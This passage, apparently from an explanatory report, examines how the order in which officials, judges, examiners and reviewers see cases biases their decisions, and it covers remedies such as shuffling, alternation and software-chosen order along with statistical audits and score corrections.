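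A few students reacted in the opposite way. In the injury case, some gave very light punishments (supervision or short detention), most commonly among those who had the harsh list. Some of these students explained in interviews that the injury looked much less serious than the cases beside it. Apparently, most readers could take the list as a guide while others saw the injury in contrast to it.

### The order of evidence in a file

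An official deciding a single case still receives its documents in some order, and that order can lead the official to give more weight to early evidence (primacy) or late evidence (recency).

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) explains how recency can arise. In a simple version, an official holds a belief between 0 and 1 and revises it after each document:

*after supporting evidence: new belief = old belief + strength × (1 − old belief)*

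*after opposing evidence: new belief = old belief − strength × old belief*

Suppose an asylum caseworker starts with a belief of 0.5 that an applicant's account is true. The file contains a medical report that supports the account and a wrong date that counts against it, each with a strength of 0.4.

| Order | Start | After the first document | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical report, then wrong date | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
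| Wrong date, then medical report | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

The caseworker ends up doubting the applicant if the unfavourable document comes second and believing the applicant if the favourable one does. The second document has more effect because the first leaves the belief further to move in the opposite direction. A belief of 0.70, for example, can fall further than a belief of 0.50. In this version, the final beliefs in the two orders differ by the product of the two documents' strengths (here 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), whatever the starting belief. The difference is therefore largest in files with strong evidence on both sides. If both documents point the same way, their order makes no difference.

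By the rules of probability, the order of a fixed set of evidence should not affect the conclusion. Each document multiplies the odds by some number, and multiplication gives the same answer in any order. If the medical report doubles the odds and the wrong date halves them, a caseworker who starts at 0.5 should also finish at 0.5, whichever they read first.

By contrast, the model predicts that someone who forms no view until the end tends to start from the first items and make one adjustment for all the rest, which can give the early items more weight. A file may therefore produce primacy or recency depending on when the official has to commit to an opinion, and software can influence that timing.

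### Judges, prosecutors, attorneys and laypeople

Most experiments on the order of evidence use students. *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 80 Polish legal professionals and 40 people with no legal background. All read summaries of the same six real criminal cases. Each summary had one part that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence, and the researchers varied which came first. Participants rated the suspect's guilt from 1 to 10 after reading both parts and, in half of the cases, also after the first part.

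All four groups showed recency. Suspects looked guiltier when the incriminating part came last.

| Group | Participants | Difference between the two orders, in points on the 1–10 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 40 | 1.3 |
| Prosecutors | 18 | 1.1 |
| Attorneys | 22 | 0.7 |
| Laypeople | 40 | 1.9 |

In the study by Wojciechowski and colleagues, the effect was smaller in every professional group than among laypeople. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the researchers conclude that nothing shows professionals to be less affected. But a study with 18 prosecutors and 22 attorneys could easily miss a real difference, so it is safer to conclude only that legal training and experience did not remove the effect.

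The belief-adjustment model fits the size of the order effect fairly well. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' average rating was 0.76 after an incriminating first part and 0.36 after an exonerating one. If participants started at 0.5, these ratings imply evidence strengths of about 0.52 and 0.28, and a gap of 0.15 between the final ratings in the two orders. The actual gap, averaged over all participants, was also about 0.15. The fit is partly luck, since a different starting belief would change the prediction. The model also puts the final ratings too high, at 0.55 and 0.69, when the actual average was about 0.5.

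Giving a rating halfway through made the final one more extreme. After reading the exonerating part, participants who had rated the incriminating part moved further towards innocence than those who had read it without rating it. The opposite effect is also a concern, because people may defend an early opinion. In an experiment by Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo, mock jurors with a tentative verdict interpreted new evidence in its favour.

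Participants read the booklets at home over about two weeks, so nobody could check that they followed the order. A supervised repeat with psychology students produced the recency effect again, on a first reading and three weeks later, but the effect of the halfway rating appeared only the first time. A larger problem is that the cases were unusually likely to produce order effects, because real files seldom divide evenly into a half for guilt and a half for innocence. Judging by the model, order would probably matter much less in a file with mostly one-sided evidence.

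Results from other experiments vary. Craig McKenzie and colleagues found only a small recency effect, with an average probability of guilt of 0.72 when a weak defence followed a strong prosecution and 0.75 when the defence came first. George Bergus and colleagues found a recency effect in family doctors' diagnoses, but Claire Heard and colleagues found no order effect when they revisited the task with a different layout. Heard's team thought one reason might be that the original study had asked the doctors for an initial judgment. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie found that evidence swayed mock jurors more when it followed the order of a story, wherever the strongest items fell.

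### Somebody has to choose the order

Any screen that shows names, options or documents must put them in some order. Alphabetical order is a design choice, even if it can look neutral, and like other sorting rules it disadvantages some people. Sorting by date of application may put people who waited for a lawyer or a foreign document last. Sorting by risk score groups the cases that appear worst, where carryover from one case to the next is hardest to separate from merit. Random order distributes the disadvantage more evenly but does not remove the drift in judgment that causes it.

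The order of documents within a file can also influence a decision. A document viewer that opens the newest document first leaves an official with a different last impression from one that starts with the original application. A form can have a similar effect if it asks for a provisional view after the interview but before the supporting documents. If a language model summarises the file, its summary also puts the contents in an order, and such models have position biases of their own.

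An agency should therefore treat a default order like any other rule that can affect a decision. A named person should approve it, give a reason for it and check who usually ends up last. The software should also record the order in which each official opened cases and documents, and keep the original time stamps when somebody later changes a decision. In the Michigan data, such a record would have shown whether students complained because they were marked late or only appeared to have been marked late because they had complained.

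## Changing the order in which cases are reviewed

If a fixed order always puts the same people last, the simplest remedy is to shuffle the queue. An office can also give each official a different order, add breaks, or let software choose the next file. These measures all take effect before the official decides, so nobody has to reopen a decision, but they address different order effects.

### Random order

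Suppose a student's place in the marking queue typically shifts her mark by 2 points out of 100. If her surname always puts her near the end, as in Canvas's default order, she might lose 2 points on every assignment, which would lower her average by 2 points. If the software shuffles the queue each time, she loses points on some assignments and gains them on others. Over 40 assignments, the typical effect on her average is 2 divided by the square root of 40, or about 0.3 points.

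Shuffling cases gives every asylum seeker the same risk of being reviewed right after a grant, but some applicants will still end up in that position. Because an applicant gets only one first decision, the effect of case order can't average out over several decisions.

Shuffling therefore removes the systematic disparity but not the order effects that cause it. Much of the evidence for carryover comes from queues that were already in random or nearly random order, including the German grant interviews.

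Randomising the order can also be hard to defend in public. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026) point out in *Anchor-proofness in Voting* that it may raise concerns about transparency and legitimacy in elections, and that a procedure may have to be fair every time, not only on average. An applicant who was refused after being randomly given an unfavourable place in the order could make the same complaint.

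### A fresh order for each question and each reader

An office can reduce the role of luck by assessing the same case in several random orders. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural research to public policy, tested this design for Applied, a hiring platform it had spun out. About 150 online reviewers rated anonymous answers that 80 real job applicants had given to four work-related questions. Each reviewer rated 100 answers from one to five stars, finishing the answers to one question before starting the next. The software reshuffled the answers for every reviewer and question.

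The average rating was 3.35, but the answers that reviewers saw first averaged 3.52. That difference of 0.17 was as large as the gap between the candidates ranked 1st and 12th, or between the 12th, who was borderline for an interview, and the 29th, who would have been rejected. The advantage recurred with each new question, so a candidate who was reviewed first on all four questions would gain the full 0.17 in that reviewer's average, while one who was reviewed first on a single question would gain only about 0.04.

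Reviewers also gave lower scores after one of the ten best answers and higher scores after one of the ten worst. A poor answer still raised the scores of the answers two and three places later. Shuffling the answers to each question separately doesn't prevent this contrast effect, but it gives a candidate different neighbours for each question.

The Behavioural Insights Team concluded that Applied's design was optimal, but its test could not show this because every reviewer saw shuffled batches. There was no comparison with reviewers who read whole applications or kept to one order. The case for the design is mathematical, in that averaging scores given in different orders should reduce the effect of any one order. The design also suits only material that can be judged in separate pieces. A caseworker can't sensibly judge an asylum interview apart from the documents that support or contradict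 it.

When two officials read every case, software can give them the cases in opposite orders. In a queue of 40, if one official reads a case third, the other reads it 38th, and the two positions always add up to 41. If both officials' strictness changes by the same steady amount along the queue, the combined effect is the same for every case. Each case also follows a different one in each reading.

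In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) compared reading orders for the mammograms (breast X-rays) of 1,194,147 women at 46 English screening centres. Two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. For each batch, software randomly assigned the readers to the same order or opposite orders. The researchers expected readers to miss more cancers as a batch went on, and hoped that with opposite orders, at least one reader would be alert for each woman.

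Having the two readers review cases in opposite orders made no significant difference. The screening centres detected cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders were opposite and 0.87% when they were the same. The corresponding recall rates were 4.14% and 4.17%, and the readers disagreed in 3.43% and 3.48% of cases.

The expected decline in alertness did not appear, so the change had little to correct. The odds of a reader detecting a cancer were almost the same for the 40th case as for the first. But readers recalled fewer women as they went on, from 6.4% of those in first place to 4.6% of those in 40th. Opposite orders may have spread the extra recalls more evenly along the batch, which would not change the total. The trial is therefore strong evidence that opposite orders don't make this kind of screening more accurate, but it provides little evidence on whether they make it fairer.

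Readers also did not always follow the assigned order. In the opposite-order group, the readings for 13% of women did not go as planned, for example because a reader overrode the order or opened cases by barcode. Some readers found the reverse order harder because they had to reverse the paperwork too.

### Breaks and batch size

A break should help with fatigue, where there is any, and it can also weaken carryover, as it did in the German grant interviews.

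Smaller batches could make order effects worse. Carryover in those interviews was strongest for the second and third candidates. If evaluators start afresh after a break, dividing twelve interviews into four batches of three would put eight candidates in second or third place instead of two. It would also put four candidates in first place instead of one, and officials often treat the first case differently. The hiring reviewers were more generous to it, while the Lausanne law professors were slightly harsher.

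In mammography, shorter batches would probably cause more false alarms, because readers recalled the most women at the start of a batch without finding more cancers. Applied Radiology's *U.K. Study* reports that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues thought batches of up to 60 were likely to be beneficial. With breast MRI scans, which contain more images, accuracy tended to worsen beyond 50 scans per batch, according to *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*. These batch sizes don't transfer directly to administrative offices, because a reader gets through 40 mammograms in 20 to 30 minutes, while a single asylum hearing can take several hours.

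### Warnings, dissimilar neighbours and extra interviews

The easiest remedy is to keep the order and warn evaluators about its effect. In January 2023, the German study grant programme added a passage on contrast effects to the briefing that evaluators hear before their interviews. The programme told them how much a yes vote for one candidate had lowered the next candidate's chances. It also advised them to focus on the selection criteria, to review the candidates in a different order when settling their final ratings, and to reflect on the circumstances of each interview.

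Radbruch and Schiprowski compared interviews before and after the change and found no significant reduction in carryover. If anything, it was slightly stronger afterwards. They conclude that the briefing did not cut carryover by half or more. Their simplest comparison supports this, but when they also allow for seasonal differences in earlier years, the margin of error is wide enough that a halving remains possible. The intervention was also light, so longer training might reduce carryover more.

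They then simulated a different order. Carryover was stronger between similar candidates, so their program started with a random candidate and repeatedly chose the next one to be as unlike the previous one as possible. It compared candidates by gender, field of study, migration background and whether their parents had been to university. The simulated carryover fell by about 40%, which would cut the gap between candidates who follow a yes and those who follow a no from almost 6 percentage points to about 3.4. Using gender alone reduced carryover by about 20%.

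This method does not depend on guessing which candidates are strong, but it does require the agency to arrange the queue using characteristics such as gender and migration background. That may be hard to justify even if every applicant benefits equally. The simulation also assumes that evaluators would react to dissimilar neighbours in the new order as they did in the old one, but no evaluator has worked through a queue arranged this way.

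Radiologists have tried the opposite approach, grouping similar images so that the eye can adapt to them. AuntMinnie's *Mammogram reads improve when arranged from low to high breast density* describes a study in which a team led by Jessie Gommers and Sarah Verboom ordered mammograms by density, lowest first. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2024), 13 radiologists read images from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. They averaged 24.3 seconds per case in this order and 27.9 seconds in random order, with no significant change in the share of cancers they found or of healthy women they correctly cleared. Grouping similar files might speed up office work too, but in interviews and asylum hearings it would put together the cases between which carryover is strongest.

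Adding assessments can reduce the order effect on the final decision without changing any single assessment. In the German processes, two of each candidate's three assessments followed another candidate's interview. Radbruch and Schiprowski calculate that halving the effect of the previous candidates would take about ten assessments per candidate. Nine of the ten would then follow another candidate's interview, and the chance variation in an average of nine is √(2/9), or 47%, of that in an average of two. Few agencies could afford ten interviews per applicant.

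Radbruch and Schiprowski therefore also propose that software flag an assessment if the evaluator has just seen an unusually strong or weak candidate and the assessment could change the final decision. The committee could then discuss the candidate further or arrange another interview. They have not tested this proposal. A low threshold for flagging would waste interviews on candidates whom the order had not affected, while a high threshold would miss some affected candidates.

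### Alternating strong and weak files

If software can guess which files are weak, it can place them between the borderline ones. Suppose an official has three borderline files and three weak ones, which the official always refuses. Under the earlier formula with a carryover of −0.3, a borderline file has a 50% chance of approval after a refusal and a 42.6% chance after an approval. Assume the official treats the first file of the day as if it followed a refusal.

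If the official reads the three clear refusals first, the first borderline file has a 50% chance of approval. The second has a 50% chance of following an approval, which would lower its chance of approval by 7.4 percentage points, so its overall chance is 46.3%. The third has a 46.6% chance. If the software alternates the two kinds of file, every borderline file follows a refusal and has a 50% chance.

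Only one random shuffle in five keeps all three borderline files apart. Each has an average chance of 48.8% before the shuffle, but the shuffle will put some in better positions than others.

Alternation gives the three borderline applicants the same chance as each other, but applicants in another official's queue may have a different chance. If a colleague has six borderline files and no clear refusals to put between them, most of those applicants would have a chance of about 46.5%. To avoid this difference, the agency would have to distribute the clear refusals evenly among its officials.

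Alternation can also treat borderline applicants equally and still bias the decision on each of them. If officials contrast each file with the last one, a borderline file may look better than it is after a hopeless one, and alternation gives every borderline applicant that advantage. If carryover is positive, as it was among the restaurant inspectors and the Old Bailey juries, the hopeless file puts every borderline applicant at a disadvantage instead. Interleaving had a similar limit in a language-model experiment in *AMEL* (2026). When items likely to get a yes were mixed with items likely to get a no, the models' answers showed no significant drift by position but still shifted towards no overall.

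### Software that chooses the next file

Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, went further and trained software to choose each file according to how the reviewer had decided so far. Their system works in four steps:

1. A classifier predicts the right decision from the contents of each file. It never sees the order of the files, so the order can't influence it.
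2. A neural network reads the reviewer's past decisions alongside the classifier's predictions and learns to predict the reviewer's next decision. The researchers treat the network's internal state as a measure of how strongly earlier decisions are influencing the reviewer.
3. A second program picks the next file from those still unread. It learns by trial and error which choices keep that measure low.
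4. The reviewer decides on the file, and the system updates its estimate before picking another.

Echterhoff and colleagues studied 26,174 decisions by 117 reviewers of applications to a US graduate programme. They thought it unethical to experiment on real applicants, so they tested the reordering on 90 online workers. The workers read customers' product reviews with the star ratings hidden and indicated whether they were interested in each product. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it matched the hidden rating.

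| Order of the product reviews | Correct on poorly rated products | Correct on well-rated products |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 81% | 58% |
| Alternating strong and weak | 84% | 74% |
| Chosen by software, first version | 89% | 76% |
| Chosen by software, second version | 89% | 71% |

Overall, the software's order raised agreement with the "ground truth" by about 7%, and simple alternation by 3%. These overall gains are no larger than the gains on either kind of product, so either nearly all the products were poorly rated or the mix of products differed between the orders.

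Another customer's star rating is a weak ground truth. The study counts it as an error when someone has no interest in a well-reviewed cookbook, but that person has made no mistake. For the university applications, the ground truth was the admissions committee's final decision. This is closer to what an agency cares about, but the committee relied partly on the reviewers' own ratings, and order can affect committees' decisions too.

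The study measures bias as the correlation between the reviewer's current decision and the number of decisions since the last approval. Pooling the records of strict and generous reviewers can produce such a correlation without any order effect, as with the New York asylum judges. Reordering can also change the correlation even if reviewers judge every file as before, because alternating strong and weak files spaces out the approvals. The change from −0.22 to between −0.19 and −0.15 is therefore weak evidence that reviewers became less biased.

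Echterhoff and colleagues also tried adjusting decisions after they were made. They used the number of decisions since the reviewer's last acceptance to estimate the probability that the reviewer was biased. They then let the classifier overrule a refusal with that probability. Agreement rose by about 2% for the university applications and 5% for the product reviews.

But the university classifier was trained on the committee's decisions and matched about 98% of them. Letting it overrule reviewers would probably raise agreement with the committee even if order had never influenced anyone. A fairer test would let it overrule the same number of refusals chosen at random and see whether agreement rose less. The product results also don't fit the published rule, which can only turn a refusal into an acceptance. That can't improve decisions on poorly rated products, yet accuracy on those rose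 from 81% to 87%.

This is early work, and no direct follow-up study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested live reordering on officials or other professional reviewers. The most useful result for an agency may be that simple alternation achieved part of the gain, since officials and applicants can understand and check an alternating order much more easily than one chosen by a neural network.

### The guess behind the order

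Both alternation and the learned order need an estimate of each file's quality before anyone has read it. If the estimate is based on past decisions, it may reproduce past errors. The estimate will also be least reliable for unusual applications, which often most need an unhurried reading.

The order of files can itself convey information, although Echterhoff and colleagues argue that reordering adds no risk because reviewers see no extra information and still make every decision. If strong and weak files alternate strictly, an official will soon notice that a weak file usually follows a strong one. Expecting a rejection after an approval, which is a fallacy in a random queue, would then be correct. The official might skim the next file because of its position, and this would do the most harm to good applications that the classifier has misjudged.

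Adding some randomness would make the pattern harder to learn. The software could, for example, shuffle the queue many times and choose at random among the orders that keep most borderline files apart. That would protect them slightly less well, but a file's position would reveal less about its estimated quality.

Urgent cases limit the use of all these methods. An official can't keep a detained person or a family about to lose its home waiting until a suitable case arrives to review next to theirs. A delay of several weeks would be hard to justify for the sake of removing an order effect of a few percentage points. Software can sort cases by deadline first and rearrange only those with similar deadlines, but an office that decides cases as they come in may have only two or three files to rearrange.

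### Whether a voting rule can remove the effect

A panel could try to address order effects when it counts votes instead of when it reads the cases. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou investigated whether any way of counting approvals could make the winners independent of the order in which members see the options. In their model, each member sees the options one at a time, approves an option if it is acceptable and better than all those seen so far, and can't withdraw an approval later.

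Suppose five members find projects A and B both acceptable, but two prefer A and three prefer B. If everyone sees A first, the two who prefer A approve only A, while the other three approve A and then B. A wins by five votes to three. If all members see their favourite first, each approves only that project, and B wins by three votes to two.

Fioravanti and Terzopoulou prove that only rules that produce the same result whatever the votes are completely safe from this effect. Under any other rule, changing one member's ballot changes the winners in at least one situation. They show that the order in which that member sees the options can be enough to cause such a change.

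For some sets of preferences, the order of review still does not affect which project wins. Under ordinary approval voting, where the option with the most approvals wins, a project wins in every order if the members who like it best outnumber those who find any other single project acceptable. For example, if four of five members like A best and only three find B acceptable, A always beats B. But nobody can know in advance that a panel's preferences will fit this pattern.

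The model is deliberately extreme. Real panel members may mark down a good project after an excellent one without rejecting it, and they can revise their scores at the end. The result shows that no counting rule guarantees protection against order effects, but it does not show that order will often change the winner.

Someone who arranges the options could also exploit the order effect. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou show that under many sensible rules, including approval voting, an organiser who knows nothing about the members' preferences has no order that is sure to work in their favour. But even limited information, such as how many members find each option acceptable, can be enough to make such an order possible. A panel should therefore keep its members' preliminary scores from whoever sets the agenda. This would also prevent that person from using the scores to separate the borderline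 cases.

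## Auditing the record and correcting scores afterwards

Changing the reading order doesn't help applicants whose cases have already been decided. An agency's log usually records who decided each of those cases, when, and with what result. The agency can often use these records to estimate carryover across an office, but not to identify which decisions it changed.

### Comparing each decision with the one before

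The basic audit is a regression with one row for each case:

*decision = constant + b × previous decision + controls + error*

Both decisions count as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, so *b* is the change in the chance of approval when the official approved the previous case rather than refused it. If cases arrive in random order and the controls capture each official's base rate, *b* should be close to zero.

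The controls that Chen and colleagues used for asylum judges are a good template. To account for the merit of each case, they included the applicant's nationality, route to court and family size, and whether there was a lawyer. They also included the judge's and the court's average grant rates in similar cases. To account for changes over time, they included the part of the day and the number of grants in the last five decisions by *other* judges in the same court.

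They also controlled for the number of grants in the judge's own last five decisions. With this control, *b* compares judges who have the same number of recent grants but differ in whether their latest decision was a grant. This helps to distinguish carryover from an unspoken quota, but it can understate the full effect of a grant if earlier grants also make a judge stricter. An agency should run the regression with and without this control.

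The controls for base rates are essential, as the New York judges showed. Suppose two judges decide equally many cases, one grants 10% and the other 80%, and neither reacts to the previous case. In their combined record, 72% of cases after a grant are granted, compared with 23% of those after a denial. Without these controls, the regression would wrongly show a positive carryover of about 50 percentage points.

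The merit of each case is the hardest thing to measure. The loan experiment in India had borrowers' repayment records, but few agencies learn which of their decisions were right. If two officials assess every case, the auditor can use one official's score as a measure of merit when studying the other, as Radbruch and Schiprowski did with interviewers. If not, a second official could reread a random sample of files. A rough measure of merit makes *b* less precise but does not bias it, provided the queue is truly random. Otherwise, differences in merit that the measure misses can be mistaken for carryover.

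### Using the next case as a placebo

A placebo test repeats the analysis with something that could not have caused the decision, such as the next case, which the official had not yet opened. If the next case seems to affect the decision as much as the previous one does, neighbouring cases probably have something in common, such as their type or lawyer.

The placebo test must use the merit of the next case rather than the decision on it. With carryover, the current decision influences the next one, so the two are correlated whichever one the auditor tries to explain. An auditor who used the next decision would find a "placebo effect" in offices with real carryover, and might wrongly dismiss the evidence of carryover.

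Even the correct test may give a nonzero result. In the German grant interviews, later candidates also affected earlier ratings because evaluators could still revise them, though the previous candidate had a much larger effect. An agency whose officials can reopen a file before signing the decision should expect a similar pattern.

Radbruch and Schiprowski also repeatedly shuffled the recorded order of the interviews within each sequence and estimated the effects again each time. Shuffling keeps the candidates and ratings the same but should remove any effect of the real order. Any correlation that the statistical method itself creates should remain.

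### The false correlation from subtracting averages

Subtracting each official's average, which economists call controlling for fixed effects, creates a false correlation whose size is easy to calculate. Chen and colleagues avoided this method for the asylum judges.

After the subtraction, an official's *T* results must add up to zero. If one of them is *d*, the other *T* − 1 must add up to −*d*, so they average −*d*/(*T* − 1). Independent decisions will therefore have a correlation of

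*−1 / (T − 1)*

With 11 cases per official, the false correlation is −0.10, so each approval would appear to lower the next applicant's chance by 10 percentage points even though the officials had no bias. With six cases, the false correlation is −0.20.

The false effect shrinks as each official decides more cases, but auditors with large datasets also look for smaller effects. The asylum judges averaged 421 decisions each, which produces a false effect of about 0.24 percentage points. That is about half the 0.5-point drop that Chen and colleagues estimated for all decisions, so it was worth avoiding.

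The same arithmetic can mislead an auditor who checks whether a queue was random. Candidates can't be their own neighbours, so anyone better than the day's average must have neighbours who are worse on average. With three interviews a day, as at the German consulting firm, this creates a false correlation of −0.50 between the merits of neighbouring candidates. Without a correction, it would look as if the human resources department had deliberately alternated strong and weak candidates. Radbruch and Schiprowski corrected for this and found no sign of such sorting.

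The false correlation is as strong between distant cases as between neighbouring ones, so shuffling the cases does not remove it. If each official has 11 cases and the measured correlation is −0.15, shuffled versions of the record will average about −0.10. The remaining −0.05 or so could come from the real order.

### Sorted queues, small effects and many subgroups

Offices that don't randomise their queues usually group similar cases, by accident or for convenience. An auditor who finds a negative *b* in such an office can be fairly confident that grouping did not cause it. A positive *b* is much weaker evidence of an order effect, because grouping alone could produce it.

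The mix of cases can also change during the day, as it did in the Lausanne law exams. The auditor should check whether recorded merit changes with a case's place in the queue, and whether the merit of one case predicts that of the next. Neither check can rule out differences that the agency never recorded.

Even in a random queue, detecting small effects requires a long record. If decisions are independent, the standard error of *b* is about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of cases. An audit has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.8 standard errors at the usual 5% significance level, so it needs about (2.8/*b*)² cases to have that chance.

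| Fall in the chance of approval after an approval | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 13 points (German consulting firm) | 460 |
| 7.4 points (borderline file with a carryover of −0.3) | 1,400 |
| 3.3 points (asylum judges, narrowest group) | 7,200 |
| 0.5 points (asylum judges, all decisions) | 310,000 |

An official who decides 400 cases a year would need 18 years to produce enough data to detect an effect of 3.3 points. An audit can therefore detect such an effect across an office but seldom in one official, so managers should not use it to appraise staff.

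Dividing the record into subgroups makes false positives more likely. An auditor who tests 20 unrelated subgroups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result even if there are no real effects. Radbruch and Schiprowski registered their main analysis of the grant interviews before they received the data. An agency could do the same by writing down its regression, controls and subgroups before anyone opens the log.

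If several officials score the same cases on several criteria, a more detailed model can estimate more than *b*. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) adds two order effects to a standard statistical model of ratings. The first is how far the quality of the previous person changes each rater's severity. A value of 0.2 means that a person one unit better than average makes the rater 0.2 units stricter with the next person. The second is how sharply raters distinguish strong from weak performances at each place in the sequence.

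This second measure could show whether examiners give more safe, middle marks when they are tired. But Mignemi and colleagues estimate one curve for all examiners, so it describes the group rather than any individual. Their model also has no term for examiners becoming stricter as they mark more work. An agency would have to add one to detect the kind of decline found in the Michigan marking records.

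### When a decision changes the next case

The audit regression assumes that a decision may affect how the official judges the next case, but not the next case itself. In some services it affects both. For example, if a patient's transplant team accepts a donor organ, patients further down the list lose the chance of that organ, and their teams face a different choice. A correlation between the teams' decisions would therefore be poor evidence of bias.

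David and colleagues use transplants to motivate a method for such services, which they then apply to the emergency department described earlier. They estimate a *lag effect*, which is the average difference in a later patient's outcome if the doctor had sent the current patient to the area for less urgent cases instead of a traditional room. The estimation has three steps:

1. Predict each routing decision from the patients' characteristics and the four previous decisions.
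2. Where necessary, give more weight to decisions that were unlikely according to this prediction, so that the patients sent to each area become comparable.
3. Compare the outcomes of the *next* patients, again controlling for the characteristics of both patients.

The result is doubly robust, meaning it is reliable if either the model of the routing decisions or the model of the outcomes is correct. The method also accounts for the way a decision can change how many cases follow. For example, a slow case may mean the doctor sees fewer patients that day, and a patient who never arrives has no outcome to compare.

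Sending one patient to the less urgent area raised the next patient's chance of going there by 2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.6). The next patient also had 0.04 more tests on average. There was no clear effect on how long the next patient waited for an admission or discharge decision.

This is positive carryover, but the doctors may have been right. David and colleagues controlled for the number of patients in the department, but not for the number of free rooms. If the traditional rooms are full, a doctor may sensibly send several patients in a row to the other area. David and colleagues warn that an unrecorded common cause of this kind would undermine the estimate. Their method also requires every case to have some chance of either decision, so it doesn't work for a type of application that officials always refuse.

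An office that allocates emergency housing or detention beds would have the same problem. It should record what was available at the time of each decision, because otherwise nobody can later tell whether a decision was a sensible reaction to a shortage or a reaction to the previous case.

### Adjusting for position

If an audit finds an order effect, the agency could try to remove it from the scores. The simplest way is to estimate how much each place in the sequence adds to a score and subtract that amount.

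*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) used a related method in a study of how well language models do workplace tasks. In one wave, raters saw the models' answers in random order, which separated the effect of position from the answers' quality. The study then adjusted the ratings from the non-random wave and recalculated which answers reached the success threshold of 7.

As written, the published formula adds the estimated position effect to each rating instead of subtracting it, which would double the bias. This may be only a mistake in the write-up, but the same kind of mistake in an agency's software could turn passes into failures without anybody noticing.

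A fixed adjustment for each position can't correct every kind of order effect, even if it has the right sign. When Wang and Pananjady asked online workers to rate the sizes of circles, the workers rated the largest circle higher when it came later, but rated the two smallest lower. They had avoided extreme ratings at the start. Adding the same amount to every early score would help the best early candidates but overrate the worst.

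### Recovering the order from relative scores

Wang and Pananjady's correction deals with this caution. It applies when officials score each case relative to the others, for example by estimating whether an applicant is in the top 10%. With *t* for the case's position and *r* for its rank among the cases so far, counting from the worst, their model is:

*score = r / (t + 1) + noise*

This score is sensible because it estimates a case's position in the whole pool, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a random queue, the cases seen so far are a random sample of the pool, and on average *t* cases divide the scale into *t* + 1 equal gaps. On average, then, a single case lies at 1/2, two cases lie at 1/3 and 2/3, and three cases lie at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. In general, the case with rank *r* lies on average at *r*/(*t* + 1).

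Suppose, for example, that the third of 19 applicants is the best so far. That applicant's expected final rank is 3/4 × 20, or 15th from the bottom. Wang and Pananjady prove that this rule gives the smallest expected squared error when every order is equally likely. The official doesn't need to know the size of the pool.

Each score is sensible when the official gives it, but ranking the cases by score afterwards can put them in the wrong order. Suppose three applicants have true ranks of 1, 3 and 2, where 3 is the best.

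| Applicant | True rank | Rank so far | Score | Corrected list, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1/2 | A |
| B | 3 | 2 of 2 | 2/3 | A, B |
| C | 2 | 2 of 3 | 1/2 | A, C, B |

The raw scores tie A with C, although C is better. The correction works because the same score means different things at different positions. For the case in position *t*, the algorithm finds the rank *r* for which *r*/(*t* + 1) is closest to the score, and inserts the case at that rank. A's score of 1/2 reflects only that A came first and there was nothing to compare it with. The same score in third place implies that C ranks second of three, so the algorithm puts C between A and B.

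With four applicants, raw scores can reverse the true order of two applicants as well as tie them. If the true ranks are 1, 3, 4 and 2, where 4 is best, the first applicant scores 1/2 and the last scores 2/5, although the last is better.

Officials could not avoid this by adopting a different scale. The first applicant always has the same rank so far, and so always gets the same score. If the applicants' true ranks, in the order they are assessed, are 1, 3, 4 and 2, that score must be better than the score for a last applicant who ranks second of four. If the true ranks are 4, 1, 2 and 3, it must be worse than the score for a last applicant who ranks third of four. The official would therefore have to give the last applicant a better score for ranking third than for ranking second.

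### How well the correction works

If there is no noise and officials score exactly as the model assumes, the algorithm always recovers the true order. It is also fast enough to update the list after each case.

With noise of up to *δ* on the 0-to-1 scale and a random queue, the average error in rank, as a share of the list, is at most a constant times *δ*. Wang and Pananjady prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor when the list is long and the noise is small. For a single case at a given position, the upper limit on its error also grows with the logarithm of the list's length. Ranking by raw scores is worse for the first case, whose expected error stays above a fixed level even if the noise is tiny.

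These guarantees describe how errors grow, but the constants are unspecified, so an agency can't use them to conclude that applicants will be within, say, three places of their true rank. They also depend on the scoring model being right, and the experiments with circles showed that real people follow it only partly.

In one experiment, 50 workers rated five circles whose size ranks, in the order shown, were 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2. At the end, 25 of them correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of these 25 had not rated it higher. In another experiment, the same five large circles received an average rating of 8.99 out of 10 after a run of small circles and 6.78 after a run of large ones.

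The algorithm improved the rankings in the experiment where the researchers had chosen orders to test for reversals. It also improved them in the experiment with runs of small or large circles, but only after an adjustment for what the workers expected before they started. Without it, the algorithm over-corrected. In a third experiment, where 240 workers saw five circles in every possible order, the raw scores already gave a good ranking, and the algorithm made it worse.

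The adjustment treats the official as having already seen a certain number of cases. The larger this number, the less the algorithm corrects. Wang and Pananjady suggest estimating this number from test cases with a known order, or choosing the one that brings two officials' corrected rankings closest together, but they leave the second method for future work.

An agency that shuffles its queue and employs experienced officials therefore has little to gain from this correction. The correction is more useful when the grant scheme or panel is new, or when the order was unlucky, such as when several excellent applications came first. Even then, the agency should first test the algorithm on cases whose true ranking it knows.

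### Why it does not suit yes-or-no decisions

Several of the model's assumptions fail when officials say yes or no under a fixed legal standard. An asylum claim does not have to be better than other claims to succeed, so all of the claims in a queue might deserve to succeed, or none might. It would make no sense to start each queue at 1/2 just because there is nothing to compare the first case with.

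A yes or no also contains too little information to recover a rank. If an official approves the tenth case because its score is above 1/2, its rank among the first ten could be anything from sixth to tenth, and the algorithm cannot determine which.

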